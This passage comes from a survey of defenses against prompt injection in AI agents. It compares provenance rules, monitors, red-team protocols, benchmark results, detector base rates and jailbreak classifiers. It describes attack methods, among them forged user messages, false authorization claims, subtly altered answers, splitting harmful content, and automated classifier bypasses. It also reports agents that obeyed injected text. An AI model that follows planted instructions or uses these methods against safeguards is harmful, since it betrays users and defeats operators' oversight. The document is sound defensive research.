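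Tests that use goals obviously unrelated to the user's task can miss this weakness. In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared such goals, for example inserting an advertisement into an answer, with goals that keep most of a correct answer and change a detail. They tested seven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and gave the attacker three tries at each task. On language tasks such as question answering and summarization, every model was more vulnerable to the small changes, by 9.3 to 35.8 percentage points when the change made the answer incorrect. The attack success rate against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist injection, rose from 3.2% to 36.7%. The program that generated these attacks had the user's request and a correct answer, which an outside attacker usually wouldn't have. An attacker can sometimes guess the request, though, because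 someone who writes an invoice can expect a user to ask for the total.

*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) concludes that when the attacker's goal matches the user's task, prompt injection can amount to disinformation, and many defenses stop working. If only one web page answers a user's question and that page is wrong, no restriction on the agent will make the answer right. Designers can still limit the consequences of a false answer. They can use ordinary code to copy important figures directly from a trusted record, show the source next to each claim, and prevent the agent's text from triggering further actions. These measures do not protect a user who believes a false answer and acts on it.

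### The argument that agents may always be vulnerable

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that the problem is one of judgment and that separating instructions from data will not solve it. They start from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that whether it is appropriate to share information depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which the sender shares it. An attacker can make a false claim about any of these that, if true, would make an action appropriate.

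Suppose an email asks an assistant to arrange a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. If the approval is real, the assistant should go ahead. If the attacker invented it and the assistant has no way to check, the assistant has exactly the same information in both cases. It must then act with the same probability, p, in both:

P(act on the attack) + P(refuse the genuine request) = p + (1 − p) = 1

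At least one of these errors therefore has a probability of one half or more. Fei and colleagues proved this limit for forged records when the forgery is perfect and TV is 0.

The theorem is correct but conditional. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that it doesn't prove such indistinguishable cases exist in every deployment, and that a trusted verifier removes the ambiguity. The refund dispute is not one of these cases, because the order record would show a different amount if the buyer's claim were true. So the "always" in the title applies only to claims that an agent can't check. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect such claims to become more common as agents gain autonomy. This forecast is plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

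The theorem also allows p to be 0, in which case no attack of this kind succeeds, but the agent refuses every genuine request that looks the same. The designer has to decide which error is worse or add a way to check whether a request is genuine.

Their experiments are strong evidence against leaving the decision to the model. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote emails meant to make an assistant running on the same model send a message, although the user had authorized only tasks such as summarizing the inbox. With three series of up to 15 tries, the attacker succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with under 1% for emails it had not refined. The most common method was to forge an earlier message from the user. PromptGuard and its successor did little better than guessing at separating emails with a false claim of authorization from nearly identical emails without one.

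The assistant's standing instructions told it to send email when it saw fit, without asking the user. A monitor that withheld the email tool during a request for a summary would have stopped every one of these attacks. A harness that authenticates the user's messages, like the one Fei and colleagues built, would have treated the forged message as text that didn't come from the user. The experiments therefore don't test enforcement outside the model. Requests that do call for the action remain difficult, because the agent still needs some way to learn whether the details are right.

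### Accepting each argument only from an authorized source

Zhang and colleagues propose that an agent should accept each important argument only from a source with the authority to set it. This is narrower than Zheng and colleagues' rule, which restricts each argument to one kind of source. For the refund, the rule might look like this:

```
allow issue_refund when {
    amount == order_record.authorized_refund
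    and recipient == order_record.buyer
}
```

The monitor looks up the order record itself and compares the refund with it, so a refund of $1,074.99 fails the check whatever the buyer's evidence made the model believe.

An operator can write such rules by hand for a tool with a fixed purpose. For an agent with varied tasks, *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) proposes AuthGraph, a system in which a model writes the rules. AuthGraph gives a planning model only the user's request and the list of tools, and the model declares which source may supply each important argument. If the user wants to book a flight, for example, the flight code has to come from the flight search. If the agent tries to book a flight code planted in a hotel listing, AuthGraph blocks the booking because the code isn't in the flight search results.

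On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, AuthGraph reduced attack success from 40% to 1%, while task success without attacks fell from 79% to 76%. With the source check turned off, attack success rose to 18%. However, the attacks were not adapted to AuthGraph. When AuthGraph can't find an exact match for a value, it uses a model to judge whether the value came from the right source, and an attacker might deceive that model.

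Zhang and colleagues did not test AuthGraph. The most similar defense they tested was CaMeL, whose policies required values such as amounts and recipients to come from trusted fields. Its task success was only 13.3%, but CaMeL also plans before it reads, and the results don't separate the effects of the two restrictions. So it is unclear how much useful work an agent can do under strict source rules when facing task-tampering attacks.

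A simpler defense is to tell the model which sources to trust. When Zhang and colleagues added a general ranking of sources to the prompt, attack success fell from 17.0% to 12.8%. A ranking written for each environment lowered it to 8.9%, and the agent still completed 99% of the tasks that contained no attack. They warn that these results may overstate the benefit, because the prompt states the principles they used to build the test cases. The model can also ignore the ranking, so this defense makes failures less frequent but doesn't limit the damage from each one.

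### When no source has the authority

Sometimes a value the agent needs appears only in the untrusted document, as when a new supplier's first invoice contains the only account number the agent can find. The operator can create an authorized source, such as a register of supplier accounts that an employee updates after confirming the details with the supplier. The agent then can't pay a new supplier until an employee has added its account to the register. Like CaMeL, AuthGraph isn't designed to prevent harm when the user has told the agent to do whatever an email requests.

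The authorized source can also be wrong. If an attacker tampers with the flight search, a false flight code still comes from the source the rule requires. Source rules reduce the number of records the operator has to trust, but the operator must protect those records by other means.

Source rules also don't help much when the agent has to weigh evidence. In one of the Amazon cases, a buyer wants $2,799.99 back for a camera and submits measurements showing that it takes 8 pictures a second instead of the advertised 20. The seller's evidence contains the planted text. The platform's policy explains how to treat measurements, but no record contains the answer "approve" or "deny", so the agent has to work it out from what both sides wrote. Without a defense, the single-reason attacks made the agent deny the refund in 8 of 60 runs. The most successful one used a made-up report from an independent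 service center. An operator could require the agent to get such reports directly from the service center, but that would prevent only one kind of lie. A cap on refunds wouldn't help either, because the harm here is that the agent denies a refund. For disputes of this size, the remaining protection is to have a person decide from the original evidence, not from the agent's summary.

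## Testing a design and measuring what it costs

After choosing access limits, labels and policies, a designer still has to find out which harms they leave possible. An ordinary benchmark run can't separate how often an attack fools the model from what the attack can do once the model is fooled. If every detector can fail, the designer mainly needs to know what the attack can do, so the first test removes the model's judgment.

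### Replacing the detectors and the model

The tester begins by making every detector return "benign". Models that make decisions inside other defenses count as detectors too. For example, if a model decides whether to widen a policy, the tester makes it approve whatever the attacker wants.

Next, the tester replaces the agent's model with a script that makes the attacker's tool calls, as Alhindi did on seL4. *Flowsh* (2026) presents a shell that tracks the sources of data. It calls such a script a Byzantine adversary and runs 19 attacks with it. The script never resists an injection, so if an attack fails, the defense stopped it, not a cautious model.

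The tester then records every call that gets through and the harm it does. For example, the earlier rule let an agent pay the landlord up to $500, so the tester would record repeated payments, which the user would have to recover. The tester would also record harms that need no tool call, such as the agent telling the user that an unpaid bill is paid.

This list is more useful than a single attack success rate. Two monitors might each let 5% of attacks through, even if one lets the attacker move meetings and the other lets them move money. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) therefore weights each harm by severity. It also reports that persistent attackers eventually get past a model-based guardrail, while attack success against a sound monitor levels off at whatever the policy permits. The tester can use the script to find that level.

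### Attackers who know the policy

A script tries only the calls that the tester thought of, so the design also needs testing by real attackers. Narisetty and colleagues propose a protocol in which attackers know the policy and can optimize their text against the monitor, forge the source of data, persuade a person to approve a harmful action, or look for side channels. Attackers should also vary the arguments of tool calls automatically to find values that the monitor's code handles wrongly. The attackers should include people as well as programs, because the competitors in Nasr and colleagues' contest succeeded on combinations where the automated search failed.

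A test has to deliver the attacker's text through every channel the agent reads, because the success rate can vary widely between them. In *CARI*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent running on GPT-5.4-mini the same text in three places. The attack succeeded in 8.9% of runs when the text was in a static file, 35.6% when it was in a log, and 93.3% when a service returned it as an error message after the agent called it.

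If the design relies on human approval, the tester has to test the reviewers too. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. It also recommends giving them some proposals with serious errors, which the system blocks before they can take effect. If the reviewers approve these, the agent is in practice working without supervision.

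### Counting the cost

Designers can often raise task success by asking the user for more approvals, so a test should report both. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) counts the tool calls that break the policy, since each one needs a person's approval:

approval load = v(τ₁) + v(τ₂) + … + v(τₙ)

Here v(τᵢ) is the number of such calls in the i-th run. The paper also measures task success with no approvals available and with unlimited approvals. Earlier studies of CaMeL and FIDES compared a defended agent that had no approvals available with an undefended agent that could do anything. Part of the loss they reported therefore arose because nobody was available to approve the defended agent's actions.

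Suppose a defended agent completes 50 of 100 tasks by itself, and 80 if a person answers 60 requests. Its success rate depends on whether a person is there to answer, and each of the 30 extra tasks requires two interruptions on average. *Flowsh* makes a similar comparison by running each defense with an ideal approver and then with none. One of its baselines asks for approval of every shell command, which would be very tiring for a real user.

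Running a defense adds model calls, tokens and waiting time. This overhead can be large even when the monitor itself is a few lines of code, because many designs use other models to write policies or process untrusted text.

### LaunchSafe's test of Progent

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues at the security vendor LaunchSafe ran part of their protocol on Progent. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both to run the agent and to write Progent's policies. They paired the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo environments with every attacker goal, for 160 cases, and ran the whole study three times. Their adaptive attack presented the attacker's action as a routine step that someone had already authorized, so that the model would add the tool needed for that action to the policy.

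| Measure | No defense, fixed attack | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Attack success, average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Task success under attack, average | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent clearly reduced the success of the fixed attack, but with it the agent completed far fewer tasks and needed about 15 times as many model calls for each one.

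The last column is much weaker evidence. An adaptive attack that does worse than the fixed one is probably a poor attack. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the gentler wording they aimed at the policy model also made the agent less likely to obey. They didn't run the adaptive attack on an undefended agent, so nobody can tell how many of the attack's failures were due to Progent. They wrote one attack template by hand and did not search for better ones. They also left out attacks that use only the tools a policy already allows, which they name as the next thing to test.

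The changes are also small, with a fall of about three cases out of 40 on Slack and a rise of about one case out of 72 in banking. The three runs gave similar results, but they repeated the same cases with the model's randomness turned down, so their agreement is weak evidence about other cases. In the workspace environment, the model ignored injections even without a defense, at least partly because the user had only asked it to read and summarize, so the zeros there can't show whether Progent works.

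The choice of attack method can nearly double the measured success rate. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* tested two automated methods against the small open model Qwen3-4B. The method that searched with a language model succeeded 45.2% of the time, while the one that used the target's gradients succeeded 24.1% of the time. Attacks tuned on small open models failed to transfer to GPT-5, so a tester should tune attacks against the model the agent will use.

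### Attacks generated for each defense

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) automated this tuning. A language model proposes an injection, the software tries it on the defended agent, and the model uses the number of successes to write the next one. The model gets six rounds for each attacker goal and isn't told which defense is running or what the user will ask. The table gives results for a GPT-4o-mini agent on 389 cases from three AgentDojo environments. DataFilter is a model that deletes suspected injections. ROPE blocks a call if a sensitive argument came from untrusted content rather than from the user.

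| Defense | Task success, no attack | Attack success, fixed attack | Attack success, generated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Protect AI | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The filters lost much of their apparent protection, while Progent, ROPE and CaMeL did about as well as before. This result is stronger evidence for enforcement outside the model than the LaunchSafe test, because the same attack generator beat other defenses on the same cases.

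The generated attacks sometimes did worse than the fixed one because Ma and colleagues required new text every time. A real attacker could use whichever worked better, so the higher of the two figures is more relevant. Information about the defense didn't always help. When the generator also received PIGuard's scores and the reasons for each failure, its success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The generator began writing text that passed the filter but no longer persuaded the agent, as probably happened in LaunchSafe's test.

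Against PIGuard, attacks also succeeded more often when the user's request left the action itself to outside content, such as asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. They succeeded in 54.2% of these cases, compared with 17.3% where the user had specified everything. Progent mostly kept both rates low, but with DeepSeek-v4-Flash as the agent, 5 of the 24 attacks on open-ended requests succeeded.

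AutoDojo's attacker is still weaker than the one a designer should assume. It isn't given the policy, and for Progent and DRIFT it developed its attacks against a cheaper supporting model than the one used in the final test. Ma and colleagues also report no margins of error, so the small differences in the table mean little.

### Tasks that change along the way

A design can seem to barely reduce an agent's usefulness if the benchmark's tasks are easy to plan. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan. An agent asked to pay the bill in a named file can plan in advance to read the file and then send the payment. On a real shopping site, the agent might be told at checkout to log in first, and then to enter a one-time code that the site emails. The agent has to follow the site's instructions, although they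 come from a third party.

All 60 AgentDyn tasks require replanning and include at least one helpful instruction of this kind. They take about seven steps on average, twice as many as AgentDojo's. Combined with 28 attacker goals, they give 560 attack cases. These are the results with GPT-4o:

| Defense | Task success, no attack | Task success, under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 56% | 38% |
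| Spotlighting | 55% | 52% | 28% |
| PIGuard | 10% | 1% | 2% |
| DRIFT | 30% | 27% | 1% |
| Progent | 7% | 6% | 2% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the four models Li and colleagues report in detail, so its zero attack success rate has no practical value here. The choice of tasks nearly guaranteed this failure, because CaMeL writes its program before reading anything and every task requires a change of plan. An operator whose agents mostly do predictable work would lose less. Progent completed 25% of tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro, about half the undefended rate. This result is more surprising, because Progent can update its policy as it works. Li and colleagues found that it had trouble assigning permissions among more than 30 tools, and that its mistakes added up until it had blocked almost everything useful.

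Li and colleagues told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, so these figures are closer to the task success expected with no user approvals than with unlimited approvals. They also used a fixed attack, which they admit is weak against the newest models. AgentDyn is therefore better evidence about lost functionality than about security.

Ma and colleagues later ran their generated attacks on AgentDyn's tasks. With GPT-4o-mini, ROPE lowered attack success from 59.1% to 2.9%, while task completion fell from 46.7% to 43.3%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, task completion fell further, from 36.7% to 25.0%. Strict checks on arguments may therefore reduce task completion less than strict plans do, but Ma and some of the same colleagues built ROPE, so an independent test would be more convincing.

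### Agents whose only tool is a shell

All these tests give the agent separate tools with named arguments, such as a payment tool with a recipient and an amount. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) instead gave agents a single tool that runs one shell command per turn. It tested five models with adapted versions of CaMeL and Progent, using 200 combinations of task and attack for each. The table shows attack success.

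| Model | No defense | CaMeL-style gate | Adapted Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.3% | 31.5% | 35.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 32.7% | 31.9% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.5% | 43.0% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.5% | 55.2% | 63.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 9.2% | 27.1% |

Neither defense measurably lowered attack success for any model. The only difference too large to attribute to chance was an increase in attack success when Progent was used with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Progent also reduced GPT-4o-mini's task success from 54% to 17%.

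Training the model worked much better. Meta-SecAlign, a version of Llama trained to resist injections, cut the attack success rate by 55% in its smaller size (from 25.8% to 11.5%) and by 74% in its larger one (from 29.6% to 7.8%). Both reductions are too large to be due to chance.

This is weaker evidence than it seems against the argument that enforcement outside the model is more reliable, because the adaptations left out much of what makes the original systems work. Nguyen and colleagues did not port CaMeL's interpreter or its quarantined model, so the model choosing the commands still read the attacker's text. Their version of Progent had to break each free-form command into parts and compare those with a list of allowed operations, whereas the original checks the named arguments of each tool. They limit their conclusion to these adaptations.

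The scoring method also favors training. A language model read the record of each run and counted the agent as compromised if the injection had influenced its actions or decisions, even when the attempt failed. A monitor can stop a harmful command only after the agent has decided to run it, so it might prevent the harm and still get no credit. Training can get credit because it changes the decision itself. In a sample weighted toward difficult cases, the scoring model also missed 24 of the 60 runs in which people judged that the agent had complied with the injection.

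The choice of attacks also affected the comparison. None of them stole data, although controlling where data goes is one of CaMeL's main purposes. Many made changes that look like normal project work, such as setting an older version number or adding a debugging option. A policy that lets an agent edit a configuration file usually can't separate harmful edits from useful ones, much as Progent couldn't block most of the wrong refunds in the Amazon benchmark.

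INFUSE shows that a designer can't expect the same protection from CaMeL and Progent after attaching a simplified policy to a shell. It doesn't show that they fail where designers can use them as intended. A sandbox may suit an agent with a shell better, because a sandbox doesn't have to interpret each command.

The harness, meaning the program around the model, can also change the results. Nguyen and colleagues replayed 456 successful attacks in Claude Code and Codex, which give the model structured tools, and only 22.4% succeeded again. Some of that drop would occur in any repeat, because the attacks were chosen for having succeeded once. Even so, a designer should test the complete agent that users will run, including its harness and tools.

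### Zero successes in 629 trials

Suppose a design passes every case in AgentDojo's original set of 629. If each attack had the same chance p of succeeding, and the trials were independent, the chance of seeing no successes would be (1 − p)^629. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^629 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/629) ≈ 0.48%

If no attack succeeds in testing, the upper bound on the success rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. At a success rate of 0.48%, an attacker with 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 99% chance of getting through at least once, so a clean test with that upper bound doesn't rule out a serious weakness. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 independent trials without a success.

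AgentDojo's cases are not independent, because many of them share one of its 97 user tasks or 27 attacker goals. If cases with the same user task always had the same outcome, there would be only 97 independent trials and the bound would be 3.0%. If this were true of cases with the same attacker goal, there would be only 27 and the bound would be 10.5%. The correct bound is probably between 0.48% and these higher figures.

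The bound also applies only to attacks like those in the test. On GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard stopped AgentDojo's fixed attack in all 389 of Ma and colleagues' cases, so the same calculation gives an upper bound of 0.8% on that attack's success rate. The generated attacks, which used different wording, succeeded in 28.0% of the same cases.

More trials would not have fixed that, but a proof can, because it doesn't depend on a sample of attacks. Dongol's fence theorem, for example, covers every text an attacker could write, as long as its assumptions hold. A designer who relies on such a proof should therefore spend much of the testing effort on those assumptions, checking that every tool call goes through the monitor and that the list of withdrawn tools is complete. If any tool can send data out without going through the monitor, the theorem doesn't apply to that agent, even if the agent has passed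 all 629 cases.

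## What detectors still add

A test in which every detector returns "benign" measures only the enforced limits. Operators can still run detectors in daily use, which may reduce the number of incidents. But because the design assumes that every detector can be evaded, no permission should depend on a detector's verdict.

In practice, a detector may only take permissions away. A tool call goes ahead if

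the policy allows it AND no detector objects

If an agent needs its user's approval to pay a new recipient, the operator can also have a detector hold back suspicious invoices before the agent reads them. But the agent must still ask for approval when the detector passes an invoice, because otherwise an attacker who evaded the detector would get the payment. Claude Code's auto mode breaks this rule because it runs most commands without the user's approval once its classifier labels them safe.

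An operator can also break the rule indirectly, by giving an agent more tools because a detector monitors it. Operators can check for this by asking whether they would grant the same tools without the detector.

### Injections on the public web

Detectors help most against crude, repetitive attacks, and most of the attacks that researchers have found on the public web are of this kind. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They added results from two search engines for internet-connected servers, then reviewed the matches and confirmed 15,387 injections. Just 54 templates accounted for 95% of them, and 99% directly told the model to drop its task and do something else.

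| Apparent purpose (some injections have several) | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |

Site operators had placed 78% of the injections on their own sites, often to keep AI systems away from their content. Khodayari and colleagues also had 13 models summarize pages that contained injections. Small models reading plain text followed the injections most often, up to 8% of the time. The rate was 0.2–1.1% when the models received the page with its structure intact.

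Google reported similarly low sophistication in April 2026, after scanning several monthly snapshots of the web. It found a few attempts to steal data, and some commands to delete the user's files that it thought unlikely to work. But malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that in July the security vendor Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency.

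Both large searches started from known phrases, so they would have missed an injection written as ordinary information, like the buyer's false refund claim. Searching this way also makes attacks look more uniform than they are. Neither search covered private email or company documents, where an attacker aiming at a particular agent would be more likely to plant text. The results therefore show that stock attacks are common, but a designer can't use them to estimate how many adaptive attacks exist.

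Even against fixed attacks, the type of detector matters. Nguyen and colleagues tested chatbot safety classifiers on a set of cases where attacks often succeeded. The classifiers lowered the success rate only from 58.2% to about 44%, while stricter instructions in the agent's prompt lowered it to 14.3%.

### A million documents and ten thousand alerts

The numbers in this example are invented. An operator's agents read one million documents, of which 100 contain injections: 95 stock attacks and 5 written by adaptive attackers. A detector catches 90% of the stock attacks and none of the adaptive ones. It also flags 1% of clean documents. On average, the results are:

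| | Documents | Flagged | Passed to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock injections | 95 | 85.5 | 9.5 |
| Adaptive injections | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Clean documents | 999,900 | 9,999 | 989,901 |

The detector stops about 86 attacks, a large reduction. But all five adaptive attacks reach an agent, so the worst case is the same as without the detector. The share of alerts that are real is

85.5 / (85.5 + 9,999) ≈ 0.85%

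or one in 118. If a person spent a minute on each alert, they would work for 168 hours to find 86 attacks. They would probably start dismissing alerts without reading them, much as people do with approval prompts.

The detector also prevents far fewer incidents than the 86 attacks it blocks, because the model would have ignored most of them. If the model complied with 8% of these attacks, the highest rate Khodayari and colleagues measured, the detector would prevent about seven incidents. At 1%, it would prevent about one.

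Real injections may be rarer than in this example. In the main web archive that Khodayari and colleagues searched, about 8 pages in a million contained one. At that rate, even if a detector caught 90% of all injections, fewer than one in 1,000 of its alerts would be real. Fewer than half of the phrase matches in the archive were real injections, and many of the others came from tutorials or articles about prompt injection. A security team's emails about attacks would set off a detector in the same way.

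Fewer false alarms would help a lot. If the detector in the example flagged only 0.05% of clean documents, it would raise about 500 false alarms, and 15% of its alerts would be real.

An operator can also limit staff alerts to combinations of events, such as a flagged document followed by a tool call that the runtime monitor refuses. Suppose the monitor refuses a call after 5% of the flagged injections and 0.1% of the flagged clean documents. Staff would get about 14 alerts, 4 of them caused by injections. The operator can handle the other flagged documents automatically, for example by having an agent without sensitive tools read them.

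Automatic blocking does give strangers a little power. Someone who adds suspicious wording to a shared document can stop the agent from reading it.

### Making attacks expensive and noticeable

A detector can be worth running even if a determined attacker will eventually evade it, because doing so may take time, skill and many failed attempts. The best evidence comes from classifiers that block dangerous answers, since testers have attacked those for thousands of hours.

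*Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports an automated attack that beat both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. The attacker learned only whether each attempt was blocked. The attack took about 660,000 queries and $330 against Anthropic's system, and about 800,000 queries and $210 against OpenAI's.

The financial cost is trivial, so the main obstacle is skill. The institute spent months developing the method, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with help. Releasing working software would mostly remove that obstacle, so the institute withheld its code and some details.

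The number of queries an attack takes gives a defender a better chance to detect it. If a classifier flagged only one query in a hundred, 660,000 queries would produce 6,600 flags. UK AISI used accounts that were exempt from bans, and says an ordinary account would probably have lost access after repeated flags. It therefore recommends looking for patterns across many interactions. A detector used this way can be useful even if it misses the successful attack, as long as it catches enough of the failed attempts before it.

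Stopping an attacker early can greatly reduce the chance that any attempt succeeds. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, stopping the attacker after five attempts instead of 100 cuts the chance of at least one success from 87% to 10%.

This works less well against indirect injection, because the attacker doesn't need an account with the operator and banning the user would punish the victim. The operator can block a sender or pause the agent after several flagged messages, but the attacker can switch to a new address. They may also practice on their own copy of the agent, in which case the operator sees only the finished attack.

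The response also has to be fast. Poireault reports that Ariel Fogel of OWASP called for live monitoring that can stop an agent automatically, because an attack can unfold in minutes or hours. A report that staff read the next morning may come too late to prevent harm, but it can still help them find out what happened.

### Reconstructing an incident

After an incident, investigators need to know what the agent read, which tools it called, and whether the same text reached other agents. Most of that information comes from a complete log. A detector's scores can help them decide which documents to read first, and once they have identified an attack, they can search older documents for similar text.

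The log has to include documents that the detector passed, because an adaptive attack will probably score low. With only the flagged documents, an investigator might not have the one that contained the attack.

In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic announced that it would keep all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days. It wants the data to study new attacks, including ones spread over many requests, and to reduce false alarms. It acknowledges that the policy hurts it with customers. Anthropic explains why it wants the records but does not measure how much they help. The records also contain private data that the operator has to protect.

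### When the harm is the answer itself

Removing capabilities doesn't help when a user asks a model how to make a biological weapon. The user is the attacker, and the harm is in the answer itself, so there is no tool call for a monitor to refuse. The developer can either keep the model from the public or release it and use a classifier to filter its answers, in which case what users are permitted to receive depends on a detector.

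Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced the best-documented system of this kind. Anthropic writes a "constitution", a set of rules about which content to allow, and uses it to generate training examples for classifiers that check the user's request and the model's answer. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but used 23.7% more computing power and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests. Participants in a public contest found one universal jailbreak, a method that works on most of the dangerous questions in a subject.

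Later testing revealed two broad weaknesses. Attackers could split harmful information into harmless-looking pieces, or make the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless when read without the question. Both methods can make the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and to 32% with another. Because the size of the loss varied, attackers may find methods that reduce the model's capability less.

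*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describes a replacement that judges each answer together with the question. A check of the model's internal activations, which takes very little compute, screens every conversation, and a more compute-intensive classifier examines only the suspicious ones. The system adds about 1% to computing costs and flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial.

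Paid attackers tried to break several versions. A break counted as serious when one method got answers to more than five of eight weapons-related questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Version | Attempts | Serious breaks | Breaks per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation design | 695,000 | 13 | 19 |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 9 |
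| A cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 9 |
| Final system, with the internal check | 198,000 | 1 | 5 |

The trend is encouraging, but it is based on few breaks. If the final system were no better than the first-generation design, testers would have found about 3.7 breaks in 198,000 attempts on average, and would have found one or none about 12% of the time. The questions and rewards also changed between some of the tests.

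No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system in 1,700 hours. The paid testers hadn't found one for the third version either, but experts outside the program did, with considerable effort and automated tools. So even if nobody in a contest finds a universal jailbreak, someone more skilled might still find one.

These classifiers screen for a narrow subject, and the people they screen have accounts. Detecting injections in office email is harder, because the same sentence can be a legitimate request from one sender and an attack from another.

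### Wider classifiers on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic relied on classifiers for a much broader range of subjects when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. Flagged requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Anthropic says this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. More than 1,000 hours of outside testing produced no universal jailbreak, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one.

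Three days after the release, the US government restricted access to the model because researchers at Amazon had found a way past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the result as routine defensive work that weaker models could also do, but *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, reports that the bypass apparently let researchers extract information useful for cyberattacks. Anthropic took the model offline for everyone and trained a new classifier, which blocks that technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless coding work more often.

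Some of the false alarms are deliberate. Anthropic sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still reaches only harmless material. Anthropic calls this a safety margin and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The margin initially covered almost all of biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported in August that retraining had cut biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, which left the model unusable for professional drug development.

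Wider classifiers can also affect unrelated work. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, are the same model with different safeguards. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) notes that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on a coding benchmark with no cybersecurity tasks. By paddo's account, every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests also ran on the weaker model that takes over after a flag, so an operator using this kind of fallback has to test both models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5.1 raises fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch, and testing found no jailbreak of critical severity.

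Hiding a detector from users might reduce false alarms, but it misleads them and is a weak defense if the attacker is assumed to know the system. Anthropic at first hid a safeguard against using Fable 5 to develop other leading AI models. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company said that people can probe visible safeguards, while hidden ones can be narrower and produce very few false positives. After complaints, Anthropic apologized and told Fortune (2026) that it would make the safeguard visible.

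Anthropic also lets only people and organizations it has vetted use the Mythos version, which has fewer restrictions. Vetting can fail too, but it doesn't depend on judging each request, so an attacker can't pass it by rewording a question.

### How four companies combine detectors and limits

OpenAI trains its browser agent against injections but also offers a logged-out mode. Its 2026 guidance on agent design recommends limits that still hold when someone deceives the agent. These limits satisfy the rule, but Codex's auto-review feature does not, because it can let an action go ahead based on a model's verdict.

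Microsoft relies most on enforced limits, because the FIDES label checks in its Agent Framework work even if nobody has recognized the attack. But FIDES is still experimental.

Anthropic relies more on models' judgment, as in Claude Code's auto mode. For Fable 5, it combines training, classifiers, stored traffic and vetted access.

In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (2026), Google's Adam Gavish writes that indirect prompt injection isn't a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from. Google says it keeps hardening its models and products, has its own teams attack them, and pays outside researchers for reporting weaknesses. Repeated testing makes detectors and models harder to fool, but it doesn't limit what an attacker can do after fooling them.

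All four companies use several layers of defense, but their documents describe different products and don't measure how much each layer contributes. Readers can't tell from these documents which company's agents are safest.

### The case for relying more on detection

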